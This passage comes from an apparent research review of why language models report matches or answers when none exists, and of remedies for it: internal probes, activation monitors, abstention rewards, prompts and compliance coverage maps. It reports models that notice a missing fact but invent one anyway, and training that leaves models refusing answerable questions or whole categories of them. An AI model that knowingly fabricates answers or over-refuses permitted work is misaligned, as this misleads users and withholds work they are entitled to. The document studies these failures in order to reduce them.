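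This seems to conflict with the medical deletion experiment, where the two reasoning models did best when the right answer was missing. The difference may be that the medical questions contained all the necessary facts, so a model could work out the answer and notice that it wasn't listed. When a fact is missing, more reasoning gives the model more chances to assume one. In matching, a model that carefully compares a requirement with each control may notice that none is sufficient, but it could also wrongly report a match by assuming that a control covers something its text doesn't mention. The 24% figure comes from only two models, both now old, so it doesn't show that current reasoning models are worse at abstaining.

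Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a system prompt (instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's question) that described when the model shouldn't give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate didn't fall significantly. The researchers recommend such a prompt as a practical measure but doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty. For a matching check, the equivalent prompt would describe what counts as no match, including controls that deal with the right subject but serve a different purpose.

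## Measurements inside the model: signals present but not acted on

When a model names an entry although nothing on the list fits, it may have failed to detect this, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. In the first case, the model needs better information or better judgement. In the second, the information is already inside the model, and new training, a different prompt or a separate program might make use of it. The reply looks the same either way, so researchers have examined the numbers that models compute before and while they reply. Most of this research is about questions that have no answer, and very little is about candidate lists.

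### A margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections, half of them unanswerable:

- KUQ has questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved research problems.
- SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage, and the unanswerable ones sound plausible but go beyond what the passage says.
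- MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several passages, and the researchers who adapted it made some unanswerable by taking out a necessary passage.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated all others as the beginning of an answer. They then defined

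margin = score of the strongest answering token − score of the strongest abstaining token.

A margin above zero means the answering token is more likely than the abstaining one. Under the softmax formula, a margin of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. The sign of the margin agreed with the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases, so the first token usually predicts whether the model will answer or abstain.

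AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It is the chance that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and collections. Even so, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining for about 29% of the answerable ones, so these models made both errors about equally often and had no general bias towards answering.

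### Which components move the margin

A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Every one of these components adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates its final scores from that total. The margin is therefore also a sum:

margin = constant terms + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

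A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. Splitting the margin into these contributions is exact only if a rescaling step near the end is held fixed. For example, one question that KUQ classes as unanswerable is whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B answered "yes" with a margin of 7.94, and a single MLP block in layer 19 contributed 8.27.

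A large contribution doesn't show that a component helps to tell the two kinds of question apart, so the researchers gave each candidate component a gate, which can turn its output down to zero. They left the model itself unchanged and adjusted the gates in three steps:

1. They set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that setting, they continued with added pressure to open every gate.
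3. Starting from the same setting again, they continued with added pressure to close every gate.

The gate of an irrelevant component opens or closes according to the pressure on it. If a gate stayed open under pressure to close, Nguyen and colleagues called the component commitment-promoting, and if it stayed closed under pressure to open, they called it abstention-promoting. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role at least eight times. They call these components the commit-abstain circuit, which made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

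They conclude that early components build up a preference for answering and that later corrections are often too weak to reverse it. The running total supports the first claim, because it rose through roughly the first 80% of the layers whether the model eventually answered or abstained. It then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through when the model wrongly answered. Training that rewards guessing could produce this early preference, though these measurements don't show where it comes from.

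The evidence on the two kinds of component is harder to interpret. Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more, when it should have made them abstain more. On average, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions, and from answering to abstaining on 3.4%. The labels may explain this, because they depend on whether a component's contribution is higher for answerable or unanswerable questions, not on whether it is positive or negative. For example, a component that lowers the margin by 2 on unanswerable questions and does nothing on answerable ones helps a model abstain, but the method would label it commitment-promoting.

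Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components made the models abstain more often. Wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 30% to 20%, but wrong abstentions rose from 32% to 42%, so the change only replaced one kind of error with the other.

### How much a classifier can recover

An average AUROC of 0.811 leaves open whether the signal was present in the cases where a model wrongly answered. A better test is whether a separate program can pick out those cases from the model's internal numbers. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components. Their network made the right decision for 81.4% of test questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.864 on the same questions. A similar network trained on components outside the circuit did no better than the margin.

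The published accuracy and recall figures make it possible to calculate both error rates, averaged over the ten models:

| Collection | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |
| All three | 30% → 25% | 32% → 13% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary abstentions. The classifier greatly reduced wrong answers only on KUQ, where unsolved problems may be recognisable from the type of question. On SQuAD 2.0 it barely reduced them, and on MuSiQue they more than doubled. A different threshold would change the balance between wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are the closest to the matching task, because the model has to judge whether the supplied text contains what it needs. If a compliance check behaved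 as they did, the classifier would mainly remove false gaps from the report and could hide more real ones.

Whether the models had internally detected the problem seems to depend on the dataset. On KUQ, the signal was usually present when a model wrongly answered. On SQuAD 2.0, the classifier mostly found no signal, though a better classifier might find one.

The labels also cause some difficulty. One SQuAD 2.0 passage says that many of the Scottish Labour Party's key figures did not return to parliament after an election, and the question asks whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not. The study counts this as a failure to abstain, although the reply corrects the question's mistake. The circuit's components favoured abstaining by 5.22, but the rest of the model outweighed them, leaving a margin of 1.37 in favour of answering. In this case, early components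 of the circuit can't have caused the answer.

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for internal signals when models judged whether a passage answers a question. It paired news articles with questions that sound relevant but that the articles don't answer. One article about American football injuries came with a question about why a team had originally drafted one of the players. The researchers added an unused token to the end of the input, recorded the model's final hidden state there, and trained a classifier on it. The classifier was more accurate than the model's own verdict for all three models they could examine this way. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B did when asked directly.

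But the comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples to predict whether an article answers a question. For the direct verdict, the models only had to judge whether the question mentions people, places, organisations or other entities that aren't in the article. A question can mention only names that appear in the article and still have no answer there. The final test also had just 216 questions. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain useful information, but not that the models' verdicts would still have been worse than the classifier's if they had been asked whether the article answers the question.

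### Reasoning models that find the flaw and carry on

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so researchers can also check whether a model mentions a flaw in a question and then ignores it, as some models did in AbstentionBench. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or faulty information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved.

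When the models failed, they either invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or repeated themselves until they reached the 10,000-token limit. On one problem that used an undefined operation, ⊗, a model repeatedly wrote that information might be missing but never stopped. R1-Distill-Llama-8B invented an answer for 28% of the faulty problems and reached the limit on 55%. Reaching the limit isn't a forced fit, and in a matching check it would probably appear as a technical fault.

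The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer, to see what the models had worked out so far. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it gave a correct "I don't know" when interrupted. This happened less often when it had invented an answer. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often right. But that request reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so a correct explanation doesn't show that a model had found the flaw by itself.

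A classifier trained on the models' internal activations distinguished faulty problems from sound ones more accurately as the reasoning went on, exceeding 80% accuracy for most models by the end. This suggests that the models discover the flaw while working on the problem, though the classifier may partly be detecting doubts the models have already written down.

The researchers then used the classifier as a monitor. When it indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, their program inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if necessary information was missing. The program could also end the reasoning early.

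| Model | Abstained on faulty problems | Solved sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

Accuracy on sound problems hardly changed, so the models weren't just abstaining more on everything. This is better evidence of an unused ability than the interruptions are. The models gave the right reason for between 53% and 69% of the faulty problems, less often than they abstained.

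Much of the benefit came from the inserted instruction. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 26% of the faulty problems. The monitor can also work without internal signals, though less well. When the program instead intervened after the model gave "I don't know" as an interim answer, Qwen3-8B abstained on 67% of the faulty problems, compared with 75% for the internal monitor. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the difference was larger, 42% compared with 74%. A user without access to a model's internals could therefore get some of the improvement if the software can interrupt the reasoning.

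### Whether a signal amounts to knowledge

Even if a classifier can tell from a model's activations that a question is unanswerable, the model may not "know" this. The classifier has learned from labelled examples, and it may be using features that the model never uses, such as the style of the question. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found that a classifier of this kind caught about 87% of unanswerable questions from the dataset it was trained on, but did about 30% worse on other datasets.

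A simpler measure gave more consistent results. It is how far a new question's activations lie along a single direction, found by subtracting the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. Performance fell by only 7.4% on other datasets, although the best threshold differed for each.

When the researchers added enough of this direction to the activations, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Adding the direction can therefore make a model abstain, but it doesn't make the model better at deciding when to.

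Internal signals may also duplicate information available without looking inside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a detector on the prompt, the reply, its token probabilities and the agreement between repeated replies. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on an open-ended task and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The study tested detection of wrong answers to cybersecurity questions, not cases where the correct answer was missing, but the result is a reason to try output-based checks before building an internal detector.

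### Evidence from choosing tools

The closest internal evidence on matching comes from the study of tools whose slots fit a request but whose purpose doesn't. Liu, Lin and colleagues greatly reduced wrong calls just by changing the strength of attention links inside the models. The models learned nothing new about the tools, so they must already have had a usable signal that the tool was wrong. For this kind of forced fit, it is reasonable to say that the models registered the mismatch and called the tool anyway.

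Other studies of tools don't measure whether a model recognizes that no listed tool is suitable. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) predicts whether a model would fail a task without tools, not whether any tool on the list is suitable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) could detect from hidden states when the listed tools conflicted with the tools a model habitually uses, and a stronger conflict predicted more errors. But a correct tool was always available, so the errors came from choosing the wrong entry, not from forcing a match where none existed.

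In their tests, five existing methods reduced errors on the list used to tune them, but increased errors when the researchers renamed the correct tool, rewrote its description or added similar distractors. None of the methods lowered the average error rate across all the versions. So an internal detector for missing controls would need testing on catalogues not used in its training.

Nearly all of these experiments used small open models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters and again improved on the margin, by 6.3 percentage points on average. The strongest commercial models are much more capable, and only their developers can check whether the same signals exist in them.

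## Trials of training and prompting that teach models to answer "no match"

Most users can't read a model's internal signals, but they can change its prompt, and developers can train it further. Almost any change that encourages "no match" will reduce forced fits, so trials also need to measure how many real matches the model misses as a result. When Eltahir and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B separate questions with "none" listed among the options, its false match rate fell from 94.5% to 38.0%, but its false no-match rate rose from 3.2% to 26.8%. In the earlier example of 200 requirements, the gap report would originally list about 2 real gaps and 5 false ones. After the change, it would list about 25 real gaps and 43 false ones, which is more useful, but over 60% of the entries would be wrong.

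### Fine-tuning on questions where "none" is right

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using MMLU's training questions. They prepared three versions of each question: the original, one with "None of the above" in place of the right answer, and one with it in place of a wrong answer. A Llama model wrote eight reasoned answers to each version, and the researchers kept only the sets that contained both right and wrong answers.

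In supervised training, the model learned to imitate a correct answer. In preference training, it saw correct and incorrect answers to the same question and learned to favour the correct ones. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on questions without a "none" option. The table shows the accuracy of all three versions on MMLU and on the harder science questions of GPQA, which weren't part of the training.

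| Test | Trained without "none" | Supervised training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original questions | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| MMLU, "none" is correct | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, "none" is a wrong option | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPQA, original questions | 31.3% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, "none" is correct | 18.2% | 24.2% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, "none" is a wrong option | 39.0% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

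(The paper's text gives 52.3% for supervised training on MMLU when "none" is correct, but that is the average for the two kinds of question with a "none" option.)

Preference training doubled the model's accuracy on MMLU questions where "none" was correct and lowered it by about nine percentage points where "none" was wrong. Some of that drop may come from the model choosing a wrong entry instead of "none", so it doesn't exactly measure the rise in the false no-match rate. Tam and colleagues point out that the comparison model avoided "none", which helped it when "none" was wrong because only three options were left.

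A simple calculation can show whether the trained model got better at noticing a missing answer or just said "none" more often. Raising the comparison model's accuracy to 57.7% on the MMLU questions where "none" is correct would require replacing a random 41% of its answers with "none", which would lower its accuracy to about 38% where "none" is wrong. The preference-trained model scored 54.7% on the questions where "none" is wrong, so it had clearly learned to do more than say "none" more often. On GPQA, the same calculation predicts 29%, and the trained model scored 30.0%. Most of the apparent transfer to GPQA could therefore come from saying "none" more often, perhaps because the model knew too little science to judge the options.

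The mix of training examples may matter too. Each question had one version where "none" was right and one where it was wrong, so the model could learn to answer "none" about half the time. That would be too often for a company with a control for 80% of its requirements, where "none" is right for only 20%. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models trained to abstain in one domain often do so poorly in others, which is another reason to test a trained model on the catalogue it will work with.

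### How to make absent examples

Few organisations have many items that they know have no match on their list, but anyone with labelled matches can create some. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* describes a simple way to do this with users' requests. The researchers made two training examples from each request with a known intent. One paired the request with the three intents that a small classifier rated most likely, with the known intent as the target answer. The other paired it with three intents drawn at random from the rest, with "out of scope" as the target. They needed only five requests per intent to train Llama 3.1 8B.

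This training cut the false match rate from 60% to 30% on requests from a company's own customer system, with the language model judging every request. Accuracy on requests that had an intent rose from 77% to 86%. Both before and after training, about half of the model's rejections were wrong. On three public collections, however, accuracy on requests with an intent fell by 0.2, 6.3 and 5.2 percentage points.

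The random intents are a weakness. Examples with a matching intent list the classifier's best guesses, while examples without one usually list intents unrelated to the request. A model could learn to tell the two apart by checking whether the options are on the right subject, without learning to judge whether one of them fits. In actual use, every list consists of the classifier's best guesses. The tool experiments showed how misleading random distractors can be.

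A developer can create harder examples by running the usual search for an item with a known match, deleting the right entry and adding the next result, so the list stays the same length. Eltahir and colleagues also kept the number of options fixed in their separate questions, because a shorter list would have revealed that something was missing.

As in the deletion experiments, a close distractor may be a valid match. Eltahir and colleagues had three models check each question for other options that answered it, and flagged the question if at least two models named one. Without such a check, training on hard examples could teach a model to reject good matches.

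### Giving abstention its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave small open models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Their method samples several replies to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. If abstentions also scored −1, the model would learn nothing from a group of wrong answers and abstentions, because every reply would have the same score. Scoring abstentions 0 puts them above the average in such a group, while a correct answer would still score higher.

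On CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B trained with right-or-wrong rewards answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. Training with the three-way reward instead lowered correct answers to 56.6% and incorrect answers to 19.4%.

The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1. If abstaining earns *r*, the model should answer only when

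*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know", using different values of *r*. The results give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" replies, in that order.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
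|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, a blind guess among four options scores just as well on average, and neither model ever abstained. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave far fewer wrong answers, but its share of right answers fell by 13 points. Granite abstained on every question, for an average score of 0.30. Its behaviour from the previous row would have scored 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78, or about 0.32, so it would have gained almost nothing by continuing to answer. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

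Reinforcement learning also can't reward a reply that the model never gives. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to 0.03% of open-ended mathematics questions, and reinforcement learning alone didn't increase this. Jha and colleagues first had to fine-tune it on examples where "I don't know" was the target. It then abstained on 39% of the questions, but its share of right answers fell from the original model's 46% to 35%.

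In the main tests of both studies, the model could abstain but was never supposed to report that a list had no match. Anyone adapting the method for matching should treat abstaining and "no match" as separate replies. A correct "no match" should earn the same reward as a correct entry, and an incorrect "no match" should carry a penalty. A fixed reward for every "no match", right or wrong, would encourage the model to give that answer whenever a match is hard to find.

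### Why training can miss the threshold

A model may not learn the threshold that its rewards imply. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically how training can lead a model to refuse everything. The slide begins if answering every question would lose points on average, so training makes the model answer less. If the tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, it falls for easy questions as well as hard ones. When the model answers with probability *a*, the strength of each correction to that tendency is proportional to

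*a* × (1 − *a*).

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so training does very little to make a model that has almost stopped answering start again. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but its effect on the tendency to answer shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as the model makes fewer errors, which looks like progress.

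The size of the penalty for errors can also have no effect, because the method samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight replies abstain, the eighth gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer set a penalty of 4.5 points to require 82%.

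Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to always give an answer and a confidence, and rewarding it for accurate confidence. Software can then withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration and increased the share of questions answered.

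Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, also favour a threshold outside the model. They compared three methods of abstention training with a two-step alternative, which trains the model only for accuracy and then withholds its least confident answers. The confidence scores came from a classifier that reads the model's hidden states. They tested the methods on three small open models and three sets of factual questions, adjusting the threshold in each comparison until both systems answered the same share of questions. The two-step method then had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, and 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two training methods.

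Their analysis suggests that TruthRL helps mainly by improving the answers. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. A threshold based on whether repeated answers had the same meaning did just as well, at 84.6%. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 changed the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. But in the experiment with Granite, a similar change moved the model from never abstaining to always abstaining. A threshold outside the model is easier to adjust, and a company can set it using its own absent and present items.

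Other researchers try to prevent blanket refusal by changing the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for agents that search for information, where refusing takes much less effort than searching. The reward for refusing is lower on questions the model can probably answer, and it falls further if the model refuses too often overall. *TIAR* (2026) also varies the reward, based on the model's replies.

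### Over-correction that averages can hide

A model trained to abstain may do so sensibly on the questions it was trained for but far too often on others. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target if none was right. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B said "I don't know" to 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training data, and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. With the TruthRL reward, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

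Over-correction can also affect just one category. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a model trained with another model as its grader can stop answering one type of question entirely, and that twelve rejected answers can be enough to cause this. The model can still answer these questions if prevented from refusing. Overall accuracy and abstention rates don't reveal the loss, so the paper recommends counting refusals by type of question. In a compliance check, if the model reports a gap for every physical security requirement, the reviewer should suspect a fault in the model before concluding that the company fails them all.

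Such errors would be easier to spot if the model gave a reason for each verdict. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for identifying the missing information. The model improved at both and kept most of its ability to answer ordinary questions. The study didn't test lists of candidates, but a gap report could include the same kind of explanation, such as that the closest control covers employees but not suppliers.

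### Changes to the prompt and workflow

Users of commercial models usually have to rely on prompts and on splitting the task into steps. The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Some trials used items with no match, while others only asked models to judge pairs that didn't match, which doesn't show how often a model falsely matches an absent item to something on the list.

| Change | Tested on absent items? | Effect on real matches |
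|---|---|---|
| List "none" as an entry | Yes | Most models miss more of them |
| Say that nothing on the list may fit | Yes | Unknown for lists; agents' refusals of valid tasks vary by model |
| Define what "none" means | No | Unknown |
| State the standard for a match | Only on false pairs | Not measured separately |
| Quote evidence before the verdict | No | Unknown |
| Judge candidates separately, then select | Yes, with an older model | Precision and F1 improved |
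| Add a second reviewer | Only on false pairs | The reviewer removes some of them |

Kim and Jung's prompt comparison showed that the instruction should tell the model to check whether the list contains a match, not only to judge its own confidence. Telling a model to abstain if unsure can even increase wrong choices. When the right option was missing, GPT-4.1-mini chose a wrong option 48.2% of the time with this instruction, compared with 41.1% with a prompt that only stated the penalty for errors.

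*SATA-BENCH* (2025) gives weak support for the same advice. It describes a procedure in which a model is meant to select every correct option and then pick a stopping option. Three small models found exactly the right set for 20% to 29% of questions when the stopping option was "None of the above", and for 18% to 28% when it was "I don't know". With "I don't know", they tended to select too many options.

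Defining "none" in the prompt could help with partial matches. For example, the prompt could define "none" as the answer when no control satisfies the whole requirement, even if one deals with the same subject. This is plausible because the option's wording affects how often models choose it, but a trial to test it would have to compare the option with and without the definition.

The evidence is better for stating what counts as a match. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *KCMF*, wrote the standard for matching database columns as rules for the model to check in order. For instance, if two columns hold different types of data, the answer is no; otherwise, the model moves to the next rule. On one health dataset, the rules reduced GPT-3.5's overly broad matches from 60 to 13 and its other false matches from 19 to 6. The version without rules also lacked the worked reasoning that went with them,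 so the reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

The researchers don't report how many real matches the rules alone caused the model to miss. On another health dataset, their full method, which also adds background knowledge, led GPT-4o to find two more real matches but also five more false ones. Clearer rules can therefore make a cautious model more willing to match.

Asking the model to quote the words that support a match before it gives a verdict might also help. If no part of a control covers suppliers, the model should have trouble finding a passage to quote, and a reviewer can check the quotation quickly. But the model might quote a passage on the same subject and treat it as sufficient. The closest evidence is the video experiment with step-by-step checking, which didn't measure the false no-match rate.

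In the record-matching trial with GPT-3.5, judging each candidate separately and then selecting among the best worked better than selection alone. A newer model might benefit less, or might reject more real matches in the first step.

Having a language model recheck doubtful matches can remove false ones. *SINT-Flow* does this for matches between columns before grouping them, which raised the F1 score of the resulting groups from 75% to 85% with GPT-5.2 and from 82% to 93% with Qwen-3.6-27B. The recheck correctly separated the web addresses of parks from those of events. But it wrongly rejected a real match between "closes" and "endDate", because one column contained phrases such as "Open Run" and the other contained dates.

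GPT-5.2 found 83% of the correct assignments with 25 tables but only 63% with 100. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to the review step, where the model confirmed fewer matches as the groups of columns got larger. A review step that checks only the proposed matches also can't recover a match that the first step missed, so the "no match" verdicts need a second check too.

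## Coverage maps and gap reports in oversight work

Researchers and auditors use language models to find out which risks a set of laws addresses, or which security rules have a control that enforces them. They often present the result as a coverage map, which shows how much of the material deals with each risk or requirement. When a model reports a match that doesn't exist, it makes a neglected risk look covered, which can hide a gap the reader is looking for.

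### A map of AI governance documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced one such map. It uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards, mostly from the United States. A language model rates how well each document covers each category in a list of AI risks.

The pilot described in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 950 documents. To choose a model, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET reports that they picked Claude Sonnet 4.5. An expanded version, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers more than 1,000 documents.

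Six documents may be enough to rule out a poor model, but they can't establish error rates for each risk. If 5% of documents cover a risk, a random set of six will include none of them about 74% of the time. The comparison would then not show whether a model recognises that risk when it appears.

The pilot found that "governance failure" was among the most covered risks. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned readers not to use this result, because "LLM understanding of 'governance failure' is not correct enough". Nearly every document in the archive uses the language of regulation and oversight, and the model apparently treated documents on this general subject as covering the specific risk that regulation and oversight fail. learnbydoingwithsteven's summary, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, gives "risk management" as an example of a broad term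 that led the model to mark a document as covering governance failure. It also reports that the team replaced a five-point scale with three levels (no, minimal and good coverage) and changed the prompts to reduce overconfidence.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current page still lists governance failure among the most covered risks. On that page, the initiative warns more generally that the model overstates coverage when governance-related language is present, and advises readers to treat the scores as broad patterns. According to the project's main page, the initiative is still carrying out a systematic validation study and uses spot checks in the meantime.

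The map's gaps are more believable than its high scores because the model is known to overstate coverage. That bias is unlikely to have produced the low scores for AI welfare or for risks from several AI systems interacting. Those scores could still be too low if documents discuss these subjects without naming them. The archive is also mostly American, so the scores can't show that the rest of the world neglects the same subjects.

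*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) describes a similar project and gives more detailed figures. A model classified what companies' annual reports say about AI, and the researchers compared its labels with human labels for 474 passages. They measured agreement as the number of labels that the model and the humans both chose, divided by the number that either chose. Agreement averaged 0.73 for the type of mention, such as a risk or a use of AI, but only 0.33 for the ten categories of risk. Two reviewers would score 0.33 if each chose two categories and they had one in common.

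The model found 97% of the passages that mentioned a risk but was much worse at identifying which risk they mentioned. The agreement figures may be slightly high, because the researchers settled the final human labels after reviewing every disagreement with the model. A map with many narrow categories therefore needs validation for each category that readers will rely on.

### Security rules that no control enforces

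Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied a mapping problem that closely resembles a compliance check. Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write instructions for it in a file called CLAUDE.md. The model reads these instructions but may not follow them. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as a "deny" rule that blocks a command before the agent can run it. Yan examined how many of the security rules developers write a built-in control could enforce.

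A program extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" and "never" from 481 public files. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and reported a matching control for 144, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers, and Yan used their agreed labels to estimate the true figure.

Under the strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong and any person who must approve it. Such a control existed for 4.4% of the rules (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). One practitioner also applied a looser standard, which accepted any control that could target the command, file path or website in the rule. Under that standard, 14.3% of the rules had a control, which is close to the model's figure.

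A deny rule can fully enforce "do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. It can't enforce "run npm publish only when cutting a release", because it would block the command during releases too. None of the built-in controls can enforce a rule against committing secrets, because none reads the content of a commit. In the false matches, the model had usually found a control that covered the right command or file but couldn't express the rest of the rule. Models made a similar mistake when a tool's slots fitted a request but its purpose didn't.

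By the strict standard, the model found every real match in the sample, but only 35% of the matches it reported were correct. That implies about 50 real matches and 94 false ones among the 144 it reported. The model falsely matched only about 11% of the roughly 820 rules that had no match, but real matches were so rare that most reported matches were still false. The prompt's instruction to count uncertain cases as matches probably added to the false ones. In a gap report, uncertain cases should count as non-matches, because counting them as matches hides the cases that most need a reviewer.

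Rules can also be missed before matching begins. A practitioner read 50 files in full and found 95 security rules, of which the extraction program had found 63. The other 32 would not appear as either matches or gaps. An error in the candidate list can do similar harm, so Yan rechecked the list of controls after the labelling. The list omitted one control and described two others incorrectly, but none of these mistakes changed a label.

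Claude Code's documented controls could enforce 4.4% of the extracted rules. The share enforced in practice may be different, because a team may use its own software to enforce a rule that has no built-in control.

### Hidden gaps and false gaps

Two compliance systems handle a missing match differently, although both had very small tests. For *AspisAI*, Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026) selected 26 requirements from four sources, including the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and mapped requirements in one source to similar ones in another. Twenty-three had at least one counterpart, and they left the other three unmapped instead of pairing them with the nearest requirement.

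AspisAI can use a language model to propose more links, but ordinary software accepts or rejects them. The software rejects a link if either requirement doesn't exist or if the link is inconsistent with NIST's published references. This keeps out invented entries and should also stop many forced fits, if the published references are correct.

AspisAI finds gaps by comparing a company's evidence with fixed conditions, without using a language model. One rule requires encryption to cover at least 95% of data, so when a simulated energy company reported 85%, the software flagged the shortfall. It found all three gaps the researchers had planted in the company's evidence. They point out that this shows the mechanism works, not that it would find gaps nobody had thought to introduce. They also tested it on real evidence from an open-source project, where it reported that two of ten controls were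 not satisfied.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the opposite problem, which tended to report gaps that didn't exist. It reads a company's questionnaire answers about an AI system and matches them to a list of 20 types of gap under the EU AI Act. Here a match means that something is missing, so a forced match creates a false gap instead of hiding a real one.

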